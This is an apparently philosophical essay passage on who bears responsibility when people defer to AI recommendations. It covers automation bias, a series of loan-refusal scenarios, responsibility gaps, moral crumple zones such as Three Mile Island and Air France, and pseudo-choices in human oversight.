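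In one example from Jovchevski and colleagues, software classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that it has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. The radiologist thinks the lump is probably not benign but trusts the software more and sends the patient home. If the patient later asks why, the radiologist can say only that the software is usually right. That is a reason to trust the software in general, but it involves no facts about this patient's lung. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this reason is not enough when someone's life or basic interests are at stake. The hospital keeps a doctor in the process to weigh the particular case, and a doctor who defers in this way has not done so.

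They think it may be rational to defer to a system that clearly outperforms people at a task they cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable amount of time.

They also limit accessible evidence to what a person with the right expertise could recognise as contrary evidence by making the best possible mental effort. Evidence does not count as accessible if the workload or a badly designed screen makes it unreasonably hard to find, and a person who misses it is not showing automation bias. They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, and conclude that if operators did not have time to verify its targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to the operators' bias.

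That is fair to people with impossible workloads, but requiring the best possible effort from everyone else seems too strict. Nobody can sustain that for every file all day, so reasonable effort would be a better test of negligence.

Jovchevski and colleagues used an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with an AI's help, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. An anonymous reviewer objected that deference may just be rational modesty. The experiment did not control for how confident the experts were, so those who changed their answers may have been unsure of themselves and had good reason to think that the AI was more accurate. The experiment also measured reliance, not responsibility.

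Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people can trust a system too much even when they are unsure of their own judgment, because the right amount of trust depends on how reliable the system is. They imagine a loan officer who thinks that a small-business owner with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with this kind of income, but defers to it because it has usually been right. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they say, we can call it biased despite the officer's lack of confidence.

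The example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. It does not show that an unsure officer with no such reason would be wrong to defer. The outcome also matters less than they suggest. The officer's deference would have been just as unreasonable if the AI had been right, and the pathologists' 38 worse estimates do not prove that changing their answers was a mistake at the time. According to the ResQu model, a poor judge should follow a good aid in nearly every case, including many where their own impression contradicts it.

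The duty must therefore be to weigh the evidence, not to favour one's own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that someone may follow the recommendation, provided they have thought critically about it. It is hard for others to tell whether they have. Experiments have also produced little evidence about whether people who follow a wrong instruction underweight the contrary evidence or ignore it. An inquiry could at least ask the officer why she thought the model was right about *this* applicant.

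### Three versions of the wrongful refusal

In the first version, the bank has tested the model on thousands of old files and found that it makes far fewer mistakes than its officers do. The model wrongly recommends refusal because of a rare combination of figures. The officer reads the file as carefully as her job requires and sees nothing wrong with the recommendation. She does not deserve blame, because her trust was justified and she had no evidence within reach that the model was wrong. The developer deserves blame only if reasonable testing would have revealed the fault. Perhaps nobody does, but the bank must still explain the mistake and correct it.

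In the second version, the applicant's tax return is on page two of the file and shows an income well above the requirement, but the model has recorded no income. If the officer has time to turn the page and doesn't, she is negligent. If she reads the tax return, sees the conflict and refuses the loan because the model is usually right, she has deferred to it. She seems more to blame for deferring, because she knew there was a good reason to approve the loan. The developer may also be to blame if the model often misreads tax returns, but that doesn't reduce her blame.

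The bank could make either failure less likely by displaying the tax return next to the recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such warnings, which they call "defeaters". An officer who had seen one could hardly claim that she had no way of knowing. But they concede that too many warnings could overload people or become a formality, and the officer's excuse would then be somewhat more plausible.

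In the third version, the tax return is in the file, but the officer has 200 files to clear that day. If reading a file properly takes 24 minutes, she can read only 20 in eight hours. Clearing all 200 leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. She doesn't have time to read the file properly, so she is not negligent for missing the return. The system to blame is the whole arrangement of model, caseload and approval rule, and the managers who set it up are responsible for it.

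In the third version, the caseload excuses the officer for not checking the files, but she can still tell her managers that they are going out unread and refuse to sign a statement that she has reviewed them all. If she signs without protest, she can be to blame for misleading the applicants, although fear of losing her job would partly excuse her.

### The responsibility gap

The first version may leave nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would make such cases common. Traditionally, the manufacturer's manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and the operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. Responsibility goes to whoever had control, so someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

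A machine that learns from experience can end up outside everyone's control. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Nobody can read a neural network's inner connections to find out what it has learned, as they could read the rules in a conventional program. A machine that learns by trial and error must also make errors to learn. If control is necessary for responsibility and nobody has enough of it, nobody can justly be held responsible.

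Adding a human supervisor does not always solve the problem. Matthias points out that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is useful because no expert is there to check it.

The handbook chapter argues that a lack of control is not enough to create a responsibility gap. People can be responsible for events they can no longer control if they knowingly set them in motion, as in the case of the driver with epilepsy. Someone who uses a self-driving car cannot predict when or where it will hit a cyclist, but knows, or should know, that it might. The chapter accepts that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

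Blame therefore depends largely on what has to be foreseeable. If a bank runs 10,000 applications a year through a model that is wrong once in 200 cases, its managers should expect about 50 wrong recommendations, though they cannot know which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistic because it does not guarantee against a particular error. But the managers can provide for appeals, corrections and compensation without foreseeing a particular error. If they don't, they are to blame for that failure, even if nobody is to blame for the error itself.

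Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they cause one. In Kiener's view, both must answer for the accident, even though each only contributed to it. He adds that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. If he is right, a questionnaire that makes people divide 100 points between an officer and a model forces them to treat responsibility as a fixed total when it isn't one.

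Kiener and Matthias disagree less than they seem to, because Kiener writes about who must answer for a harm, while Matthias writes mainly about who can justly be blamed for it. Many people can be answerable for a wrongful refusal even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

A gap in blame may not be a disaster. The handbook chapter argues that engineers can often stop the harm from happening again by repairing the system, and that society can honour a victim without punishing anyone, as it does at a funeral. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are even welcome. An applicant who gets the loan and an apology may not need anyone to blame, but someone must still have a duty to provide both.

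### Blaming the nearest person

When nobody clearly deserves the blame, it may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank and wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers reported the accident as human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident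 and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning had stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. The manufacturer, Airbus, already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots' failure.

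Elish chose famous accidents and studied how the press and official inquiries described them, so her evidence shows that operators can become scapegoats but not how often they do. The Therac-25 case shows that operators do not always become scapegoats. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of investigation had established that the manufacturer was at fault.

The operators may still be partly to blame when the system is at fault. The Air France pilots had more than four minutes to recover from a stall, and at first they had enough height to do so easily. It may be fair to blame them for some of what they did, but it is unjust to blame only them and ignore the people who designed the warnings, ran the training and delayed the new sensors.

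Fear of a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, can lead to the opposite error of scapegoating, which is blaming someone who does not deserve it. For example, a bank that worries about having nobody to hold responsible for its model's mistakes can require an officer to approve every recommendation. The bank can then hold the officer responsible for each decision, whether or not the officer could have changed it.

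### Choices in form only

A choice makes a person responsible because they could have used it to bring about a different outcome for a reason they understood. This requires that the alternative can change the outcome, that the person can tell when to choose it, and that choosing it doesn't demand a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask. If the bank's software sends the refusal letter whichever button the officer presses, the officer's choice fails the first condition. If the software hides the applicant's income, the choice fails the second. Patriot missile operators had ten seconds to use their veto, so they probably couldn't tell when to use it either. If an officer would lose her job for pressing "overrule", her choice may fail the third condition.

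Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that such "pseudo-choices" make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible, and that regulators should not accept them. Rejecting the last remaining action in the drone experiment was a choice of this kind, so it was reasonable for those participants to feel less responsible for the crash. A second option would not necessarily have changed this, because Faas and colleagues argue that it is still unreasonable to hold the person responsible if the system offers only one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

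By the same standard, observers are wrong to blame a driver more just because a car has a manual mode that nobody could have switched on in time. The manual mode did not give the driver any more real control.

Still, having no alternative does not excuse everyone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a neuroscientist who is ready to interfere with a man's brain if the man shows any sign of not doing a certain act. The man does it for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. The man could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible for it. Similarly, an officer who approves a refusal because she dislikes the applicant's nationality can be to blame for her reasons, even if the "overrule" button was broken and she could not have prevented the refusal.
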